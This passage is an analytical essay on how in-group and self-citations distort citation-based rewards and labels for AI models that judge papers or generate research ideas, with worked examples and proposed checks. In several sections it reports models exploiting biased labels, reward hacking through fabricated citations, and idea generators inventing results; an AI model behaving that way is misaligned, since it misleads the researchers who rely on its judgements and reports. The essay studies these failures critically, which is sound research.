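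The judge doesn't see author lists, so it can favour a group only through what appears in titles and abstracts, such as the group's topic, the name of its method or its usual phrases. Sometimes these are enough to identify the authors. When the judge compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a less prominent paper, its written reasoning mentioned Google DeepMind and the report's "brand power". In another comparison, it wrote that OpenAI had developed Jukebox, a music generator, and that the company's reputation would help the paper spread. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but these examples show that the judge can recognise where a well-known paper comes from without seeing the authors' names.

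The judge named the more cited paper in both cases. A company's fame helps predict citations but is less useful for deciding whether an idea is good.

### Flips unrelated to content

Flipped labels do relatively little harm if they have nothing to do with what the papers say. Suppose a judge picks the paper with more independent citations 90% of the time, and 5% of labels are flipped at random. The judge agrees with the label in two cases:

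- It is right and the label is not flipped: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pairs.
- It is wrong and the label is flipped: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of pairs.

Its measured accuracy is therefore 86%, although its real accuracy is 90%. The measured figure could be slightly lower if it had to be right in both orders, as in the tests by Tong and colleagues, because an inconsistent answer matches neither label.

Random flips also leave the judge with the right incentive, because picking the paper with more independent citations earns the reward 95% of the time and picking the other earns it 5% of the time. The flips weaken the signal a little, but they have no pattern for the judge to learn.

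Experiments on other kinds of feedback support this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Reversing 10% of those choices at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous, even if they are rare at first.

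The damage also depends on which pairs have their labels flipped. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the reward models lost nearly all of the useful signal. Flipping the easiest 30% did much less damage. In-group citations probably flip mostly close pairs, since a few extra citations can't overcome a large gap. But Wu flipped all of the closest pairs, while in-group citations would flip only some of them, and Tong and colleagues had already dropped the pairs with the smallest gaps. A model trained on citation labels should therefore lose less signal than Wu's experiment might suggest.

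### Flips tied to a topic

Now suppose the flips favour one topic, T. In each of 1,000 pairs, one paper is on T and the other is on something else in the same subcategory. The papers are equally good on average, and with independent citations alone, each side would win 500 times. But researchers on T cite each other heavily, which flips the labels of 100 pairs that T would have lost, so T wins 600 times.

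If the abstracts contain no other useful clue, the judge's best strategy is to pick T every time:

| Strategy | Expected rewards from 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Pick T half the time | 500 |
| Pick T 60% of the time | 520 |
| Pick T every time | 600 |

A modest bias in the labels can therefore become a fixed preference in the judge. Real abstracts usually contain other clues, so the preference would mostly affect close comparisons. But the 100 flips are only about 0.014% of the training pairs, so they would change overall accuracy far too little to notice.

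Testing on new pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either if their labels also come from citation counts. In the example, a judge that always picks T would score 60% on new pairs with the same tilt, but 50%, the same as chance, when measured against independent citations. The learned bias would therefore look like an improvement on the test.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that occur completely at random from errors that depend on an example's features, which here are the words in a title or abstract. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses a related problem in human ratings, where people working under the same conditions may all lean the same way. It argues that a reward model will probably absorb this shared bias, and that training another model on the reward model's scores can make the bias more visible.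 More data doesn't reliably help, because the new labels lean the same way.

The thinker could make a topic preference more visible in this way, because it chooses what to write, whereas the judge only picks between the two papers it receives. If ideas about T win slightly more often, the thinker can move towards T whenever a follow-up allows it. The starting paper limits this somewhat, although the prompt explicitly allows entirely new problems.

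The groups most likely to influence the judge are large, have a recognisable topic and post many papers on arXiv. A group that publishes on many unrelated subjects would produce flips with little in common, which are close to random noise. A dozen specialists on a rare mineral may cite each other constantly, but their papers may still have fewer citations than papers on more popular subjects.

It can also be hard to tell whether a preference for T is a mistake, because the labels look the same either way. If researchers cite work on T heavily because it is a promising subject, the judge has learned something useful.

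### Comparing papers by the same professor

Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge relies on who wrote a paper or where they work. They collected papers by computer science professors listed on CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their publications. They formed 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same professor, came out in the same quarter and had the same first two arXiv subcategories. The papers' citation counts had to differ by at least 12 and by at least half of the higher count.

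Training raised the scores of both the 4-billion-parameter and the 30-billion-parameter judges by between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points in this test and in another with 245 pairs on similar topics. A judge that had learned only to favour famous professors or universities would have had little useful information in this test, so prestige can't easily explain everything the judges learned.

The gains were smaller than in the main test, where they were 19.2 points for the smaller judge and 13.0 for the larger one. We would expect this if information about authors, institutions or topics normally gives the judge some help. But the test sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much that information helps.

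Comparing papers by the same professor also doesn't remove in-group citations. Imagine that a professor publishes two papers in the same month, one on the lab's main project and one on a side project. Outsiders cite each paper 20 times. The lab's later papers cite the main project 25 times and the side project once:

| Paper | Outside citations | Lab citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main project | 20 | 25 | 45 |
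| Side project | 20 | 1 | 21 |

This pair would qualify for the test, and the main project would be the correct answer. But outsiders cited both papers equally often, so the label depends entirely on the lab's citations of its own work. A judge that had learned to recognise subjects on which large labs cite themselves would do well on such pairs.

The test with similar topics addresses this worry more directly. Tong and colleagues used a model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and paired papers whose lists were similar. If both papers in a pair are on T, a general preference for T doesn't help predict which is cited more. But the topics match only approximately, and a group's method or phrasing can still distinguish its papers from others on the same topic.

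In both tests, the judge still does better than an untrained model when certain clues are less useful. But it could have learned both to recognise good work and to favour certain groups. The professor test also doesn't cover physics, which supplied most of the training pairs.

### Whether peer reviewers provide an independent check

The test on peer-review scores seems more reassuring, because reviewers' ratings aren't citation counts. Tong and colleagues used submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and labelled the paper with the higher average rating as preferred. Training raised the judge's score from 76.8% to 88.5%. That should not have happened if the judge had learned only which groups cite themselves, so it presumably also learned something about what reviewers value.

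However, these comparisons were mostly easy. The test used only papers from the top and bottom 10% of each year's ratings, and left out many papers on which reviewers disagreed. The median gap between the two papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In-group citation would matter most when two papers are about equally good, and the test included hardly any such pairs.

Reviewers also come from the same community as the people who cite papers. If many machine-learning researchers work on T, many reviewers will too, and they may find papers on T more interesting or easier to appreciate. Even reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can recognise a familiar topic. Ratings can also influence citations, since a paper that reviewers like is more likely to appear at the conference, where more people will hear about it.

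One published example pairs a theoretical paper on neural networks with a paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. Reviewers strongly preferred the theoretical paper, and the judge also picked it. The judge's reasoning mentioned the Amharic paper's small evaluation, which is a fair criticism, but also its focus on a specific language. Few people at a machine-learning conference work on Amharic, so we would expect the paper to get fewer citations and perhaps less enthusiastic reviews even if it were excellent.

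The biology preprints are a more independent test, because biologists mostly belong to different circles from the physicists and computer scientists in the training data. Training raised the score on these preprints by only 5.6 percentage points, or nine of the 160 pairs. On Tong and colleagues' project page, which has the figures from the first version, the increase was 26.2 points, because the untrained model's score was 45.0% instead of 65.0%. The 5.6-point increase is weak evidence that the judge's skill carries over to other communities. Biology also differs in subject matter, so the small increase doesn't show that the skill carries over poorly because of in-group citation.

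Other projects use signals other than citations, but these don't necessarily come from outside the field. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trained models on which journals had accepted a paper. It argues that this avoids the delay before citations arrive and the influence of a journal's prestige on citation counts. But the editors and reviewers who decide what to accept usually work in the same field. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether AI models propose the research that people later choose to do, and warns that agreement with a community's choices is not a measure of scientific merit.

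Asking individual researchers could help, as long as some of them come from outside the group. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposed research directions, and some had opposite preferences about the same pair. Citation counts don't show such disagreements, and they give more weight to groups that write more papers. If researchers outside topic T consistently liked its papers less than the judge did, that would be a warning sign, although they might know too little about T to judge it well.

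A more direct test would recount the citations without self-citations and co-author citations, then look at the pairs whose labels change. Suppose this reverses 50 of the 1,000 labels in the main test. If the untrained model agrees with the original label in 25 of those pairs and the trained judge agrees in 40, training has probably moved the judge towards papers that benefit from in-group citation. If the trained judge agrees in only 20, there is less reason to worry. Outsiders could run this test, because a version of the smaller judge, OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, can be downloaded.

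## Using citation scores as rewards and test standards

When a model learns from pairs of papers, in-group citations matter only if they change which paper is ranked higher or remove the pair from the data. Other systems train the model to match a number computed from a paper's citation count, so even a few extra citations can change what the model learns.

### Ratings that predict citations

In June 2026, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, described a language model that writes peer reviews with ratings meant to predict a paper's citations. They hope it will help editors notice promising papers that reviewers reject. The model first learned to imitate human reviews from AI conferences. It then practised on 5,567 accepted papers, writing four reviews of each and rating the paper from 1 to 10. The reward for a review depends on a target rating:

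target = citations / 5, up to a maximum of 10

reward = 10 − 1.8 × (gap between rating and target), plus 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7

Suppose a paper has 15 citations from independent readers. Its target is 3, so a review that rates it 3 earns 10 points. If the authors' circle adds 20 citations, the paper has 35 and its target rises to 7. The same review is now off by 4 and earns 10 − 1.8 × 4 = 2.8 points.

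| Rating | Reward with 15 citations | Reward with 35 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 10 |

Training makes reviews with above-average rewards more likely, so for these four reviews the 20 citations reverse the lesson completely.

ReviewGuard's target rises by 0.2 with each citation until it reaches 10 at 50 citations. Even a one-citation difference changes the target in this range, whereas Tong and colleagues left out pairs that differed by fewer than 8 citations. From 50 to 150, further citations change nothing. Above 150, the best rating is still 10, but the bonus widens the gap between the rewards for a 6 and a 7 from 1.8 points to 5.8.

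Most of the accepted papers have few enough citations to be sensitive to in-group citations. The papers ranked 901 to 1,000 by citation count averaged 11.6 citations, so the 4,567 papers ranked below them had at most 11 each. Ten in-group citations could make up nearly all of such a paper's target.

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model on arXiv papers to predict the logarithm of one plus a paper's citation count. On this scale, in-group citations matter most for papers that few other people cite. Adding 20 citations to 15 raises the logarithm from 2.8 to 3.6, but adding 20 to 500 raises it only from 6.22 to 6.26. Li and Jacobson also used the predictions to steer a model that proposes research ideas. A language model preferred the steered ideas to unsteered ones about 57% of the time.

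### How well ReviewGuard works

Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. They compared the order of the ratings with the order of the citation counts using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Papers | Human reviewers | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most cited rejected papers | 0.492 | 0.776 |
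| All 2,365 rejected papers | Not given | 0.612 |
| 1,000 most cited accepted papers | 0.18 | 0.427 |

ReviewGuard also gave 10.2% of the highly cited rejected papers a rating of at least 7, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. An editor who relied on it would still miss about nine in ten of these papers. Part of the improvement may come from a tendency to give higher ratings in general. Its ratings of the 1,000 most cited rejected papers were almost a point higher on average than the reviewers', and they were higher even for the least cited tenth of that group.

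One of ReviewGuard's successes was a paper on jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Reviewers rated the paper 4.75, and ReviewGuard rated it 7.7. It later received 1,037 citations, which gave it a target score of 10. The target would still be 10 with 900 fewer citations, so in-group citations can hardly explain it.

The last hundred of the 1,000 most cited accepted papers had targets of about 2.3, but ReviewGuard rated them 6.52 on average. The reward should have pushed the model's ratings of these papers down, but they were slightly higher than before it learned from citations. The worked example therefore shows which ratings earn more reward, but the trained model's ratings would probably move much less. Rasool and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.776 in a comparison with other AI models. They say this comparison used accepted papers, but elsewhere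 they report a correlation of 0.427 for accepted papers, so the comparison is poor evidence that ReviewGuard beats those models. They did not compare ReviewGuard with a simple statistical prediction of citations.

They are also inconsistent about how long the papers had to collect citations. They say in one place that they used a two-year window for every paper, and in another that training papers had three to seven years and test papers one to three. A short window would probably increase the share of in-group citations, since physicists, at least, tend to cite co-authors' papers sooner than other people's.

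If the system learned to prefer topics that attract in-group citations, its test score would rise, as with Tong and colleagues' judge. Rasool and colleagues name self-citation and differences between fields as limitations, and warn that misuse of the system could encourage people to chase citations.

### Rewarding ideas by citation class

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used citations to train a model that proposes research ideas. They posted the work in September 2026. From more than 100,000 computer science papers, a language model extracted each paper's research goal and its idea for reaching that goal, leaving out the results. Kale and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes:

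| Class | Citations per year | Reward | Weight in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Up to 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 | 3 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 | 5 |

A reward model learned to predict the class from the goal and the idea. It predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time and was within one class 90.6% of the time. GPT-5 without special training predicted the exact class 27.7% of the time. A second model, the generator, then wrote four ideas for each goal, and training favoured those with higher predicted classes.

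Grouping papers into classes makes small changes in citation counts harmless unless a paper is near a boundary. A five-year-old paper with 60 independent citations averages 12 a year, which puts it in the medium class. Another 15 from the authors' circle would raise the average to 15 and move the paper into the high class. If the paper had only 30 independent citations, the same 15 would leave it in the medium class.

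Kale and colleagues argue that Tong and colleagues' judge could be sensitive to popular topics because it compares papers with different goals. Kale and colleagues' own reward model can still learn which topics are popular, since each goal in its training data also reveals the topic. This matters less when the generator is trained, because the four ideas being compared address the same goal. If the reward model adds 1.25 points to every idea on a popular topic, all four rewards rise equally and the differences between them stay the same. A preference for a particular group's method could still matter, since one idea might use that method and the other three might not.

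### What the held-out design prevents

Kale and colleagues took two precautions against circular results. They trained the reward model on one set of 50,000 papers and the generator on another, so the reward model couldn't recall the citation classes of papers in the generator's set. For the final test, they used three GPT models instead of the reward model. These compared each generated idea with the idea from a real paper that had the same goal, and judged whether the new idea was impactful.

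| Judge | Before training | After imitating real ideas | After citation rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

The percentages are the share of ideas that each judge called impactful. They vary so much that "impactful" clearly has no fixed meaning. Still, all three judges preferred the ideas from the model trained with citation rewards. The percentages don't use citation classes, so in-group citations couldn't have raised them through the test's labels. But the judges may share the reward model's preferences, because they learned from much of the same literature.

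In Kale and colleagues' main score, an idea that a judge calls impactful gets the weight of the real paper's class, from 1 to 5, and any other idea gets zero. In-group citations can therefore change how much a success counts. In the example, moving the paper from medium to high would raise the weight from 3 to 4.

Splitting the papers at random doesn't remove this problem. If a lab has 40 papers in the data, about 20 will probably end up in each set. Its members' citations of each other can raise its papers' classes in both sets, so a bias that the reward model learns from one set could match the weights in the other. Keeping all co-authors in the same set would be a stricter test, although in a closely connected field that might put most authors in one set.

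The published weighted scores also don't fit the formula. By majority vote, 3,860 of the 7,472 ideas were impactful, and the average score was 0.763. Each of the two lowest classes had only about 1,550 papers, so the average would be at least 0.93 even if those classes contained as many of the impactful ideas as possible. The published figure would be possible if Kale and colleagues had used weights from 0 to 4. The unweighted percentages are safer to use.

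This idea generator, like the one Tong and colleagues trained, can invent results, and the test doesn't check them. One published idea for detecting fake faces includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets".

### Scoring an idea by the papers that came later

Citation counts can also serve as a test standard for systems that never trained on them. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a language model propose 200 ideas across ten AI topics, including alignment and safety. Half the time, the model could look up papers published before June 2023. Jiang then searched for similar papers among 27,589 published from June 2023 to December 2025. An idea's score is that of its best match:

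score = 0.6 × normalised citations + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a top conference

Normalised citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited. Ideas without a close match score 0. Ideas generated with access to earlier papers averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for those generated without it. A language model rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

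In-group citations barely affect this score directly. One paper in the collection had 1,397 citations, so 20 more could add at most 0.6 × 20/1,397, or about 0.009. The median score for ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403, which suggests that nearly all of a typical score came from the 0.4 for a top conference.

A group's habits could have more influence on the matching. The program that judged similarity learned partly from which papers cite each other, so it may treat papers from a closely connected group as more alike. A topic with many similar papers also offers more chances of a match. Jiang acknowledges that the test favours conformity, since an original idea that nobody pursued scores zero.

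### What happens when models write the papers

If models trained on citations also write papers, their references will add to later citation counts. In-group citations could then have a lasting effect, because they would raise a topic's labels, a model would learn to favour the topic, and new papers on it would cite the same group again. This feedback loop is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested all of it, but there is some evidence on how many references models write and whom they cite.

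Rewards can encourage longer reference lists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built an automatic judge that scored texts only on their number of citations and how plausible the citations' format, authors and venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on examples to prefer chatbots' answers to those the same models gave before they were trained to follow instructions. On answers from a different family of models, it preferred the chatbot's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it did so in only 51.6%, close to chance, which shows that it was responding mostly to how many citations an answer had.

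Naboulsi designed the judge to ignore everything else, so the result doesn't show that the judges companies use have the same preference. The result also concerns the citations a text contains, not the citations a paper receives. If a real reward did favour long reference lists, a model could respond by inventing references, which wouldn't normally help any existing paper. In the same study, asking chatbots for sources raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause this is "possibly, but not proven".

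When models cite real papers, they seem to favour highly cited ones over those by their users or their users' co-authors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The human authors had cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7 to 10% of cases, but the models did so in only 0.5 to 1.6%. The models also tended to choose more highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) similarly found that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with field medians between 50 and 100.

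This suggests that model-written references would reduce the share of in-group citations, at least at first. But Liu and colleagues apparently didn't tell the models who had written the papers, so the models had little chance to favour the authors' friends. A researcher who gives a model a draft and a folder of papers they already know might get very different references. And if in-group citations had already made a paper well known, a model's preference for well-known papers could bring it even more citations.

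Models also agree on what to cite when they can't see the authors' real names or citation counts. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models titles and abstracts with false author names and no citation counts. The most cited tenth of papers received 23 to 30% of the models' citations, compared with 16% if the models had chosen at random. Eight human experts did not concentrate their citations this way in a smaller set of comparisons, though one expert made most of those comparisons.

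In a further experiment, eight of the models each wrote 120 papers per round, which joined the pool that the same model could cite in later rounds. By the last round, real papers were cited 63% of the times they appeared, up from 33% at the start. Most papers written by models were cited about 30% of the time, close to chance. The models thus didn't behave like a circle of authors who favour each other's work. However, being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again, so the experiment leaves out the step that would complete a citation loop.

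*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) is the closest test of a complete loop. It trained models on reviews that an earlier model had written. Their reviews of the same paper became about 11% more similar, and their reviews of different papers became about 5% less varied. Judgments can therefore narrow when models learn from each other, but this doesn't show that any group of authors would benefit.

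A citation loop, if one exists, need not grow indefinitely. Suppose in-group citations give a topic an advantage of 10 points, and half of each round's gain carries over to the next. Later rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, and so on, so the total approaches 20. If more than 100% carried over, each round would add more than the last. Nobody has measured how much carries over.

### Cleaning the labels

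The most direct remedy is to remove self-citations and co-author citations before calculating targets. This has the same weaknesses as it does for an author's metrics, as three invented papers with 35 citations each show:

| Paper | Self-citations and co-author citations | Original target | Target after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' circle cites it out of habit | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| The author's former co-authors build on it | 25 | 7 | 2 |
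| Reviewers made 20 strangers cite it | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Removing citations corrects the first target, makes the second too low and leaves the third too high. It also lowers targets in general. Removing 30% of all citations, for example, would require ReviewGuard to divide by 3.5 instead of 5 to keep the average target about the same.

Classifying citations by how much the citing paper relied on the cited work could help with the second and third papers. *Crystal* (2026) rates a cited paper's impact on the citing paper as low, medium or high. A target based only on high-impact citations would keep those from former co-authors who use the work and drop many that reviewers demanded. But Crystal learned its ratings from language models' judgments, so it may repeat their mistakes.

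### Testing before removing anything

Developers can first check whether in-group citations make much difference. For ReviewGuard, they could keep the existing ratings and compare them with three versions of the citation counts:

1. all citations;
2. citations without self-citations and co-author citations;
3. citations after deleting the same total number at random.

The third version is needed because deleting any citations makes the counts noisier. Suppose the correlation is 0.61 with all citations, 0.60 after random deletion and 0.52 without in-group citations. The extra fall of 0.08 would suggest that some of the model's apparent skill lay in predicting in-group citations. If random deletion lowered the correlation by about as much as removing in-group citations, there would be little reason to discard relevant citations.

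A stronger test is to train a second model on the cleaned counts and see which papers' ratings change. This should be feasible for a model of ReviewGuard's size, since its citation training took about 28 hours on eight graphics cards. If the changes mostly affect one lab or topic, the developers would know which papers to examine, but they would still have to find out whether the original ratings were too high or the new ones too low.

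### Adding replication and expert judgement

Replications and expert opinions can help settle that, because they don't depend on who cites whom. They are too scarce to label thousands of training papers, but a test needs far fewer papers. If three experts each spent two hours per paper, a 200-paper test would take 1,200 hours of expert time.

Such a test would work best with pairs of papers on the same topic that have similar numbers of outside citations but very different numbers of in-group citations. If the model consistently preferred the paper with more in-group citations and the experts didn't, that would be good evidence of a bias. If the experts agreed with the model, the in-group citations may have reflected real quality. The experts shouldn't belong to either paper's in-group or see either paper's citation counts.

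Replication can show that a result holds, but not that it is important, so a model rewarded only for replicable findings might propose safe and trivial studies. Replication is a better test for papers that make a specific experimental claim than for those that propose a new research direction.

Other measures of use are easier to collect. *SciImpact* (2026) tests predictions of several kinds of impact, including whether people adopt a paper's software or data and whether the paper attracts attention outside research. A paper with many in-group citations but no outside users would stand out. However, these measures favour work that produces something to download, and large companies can promote their tools to far more people than a university lab.
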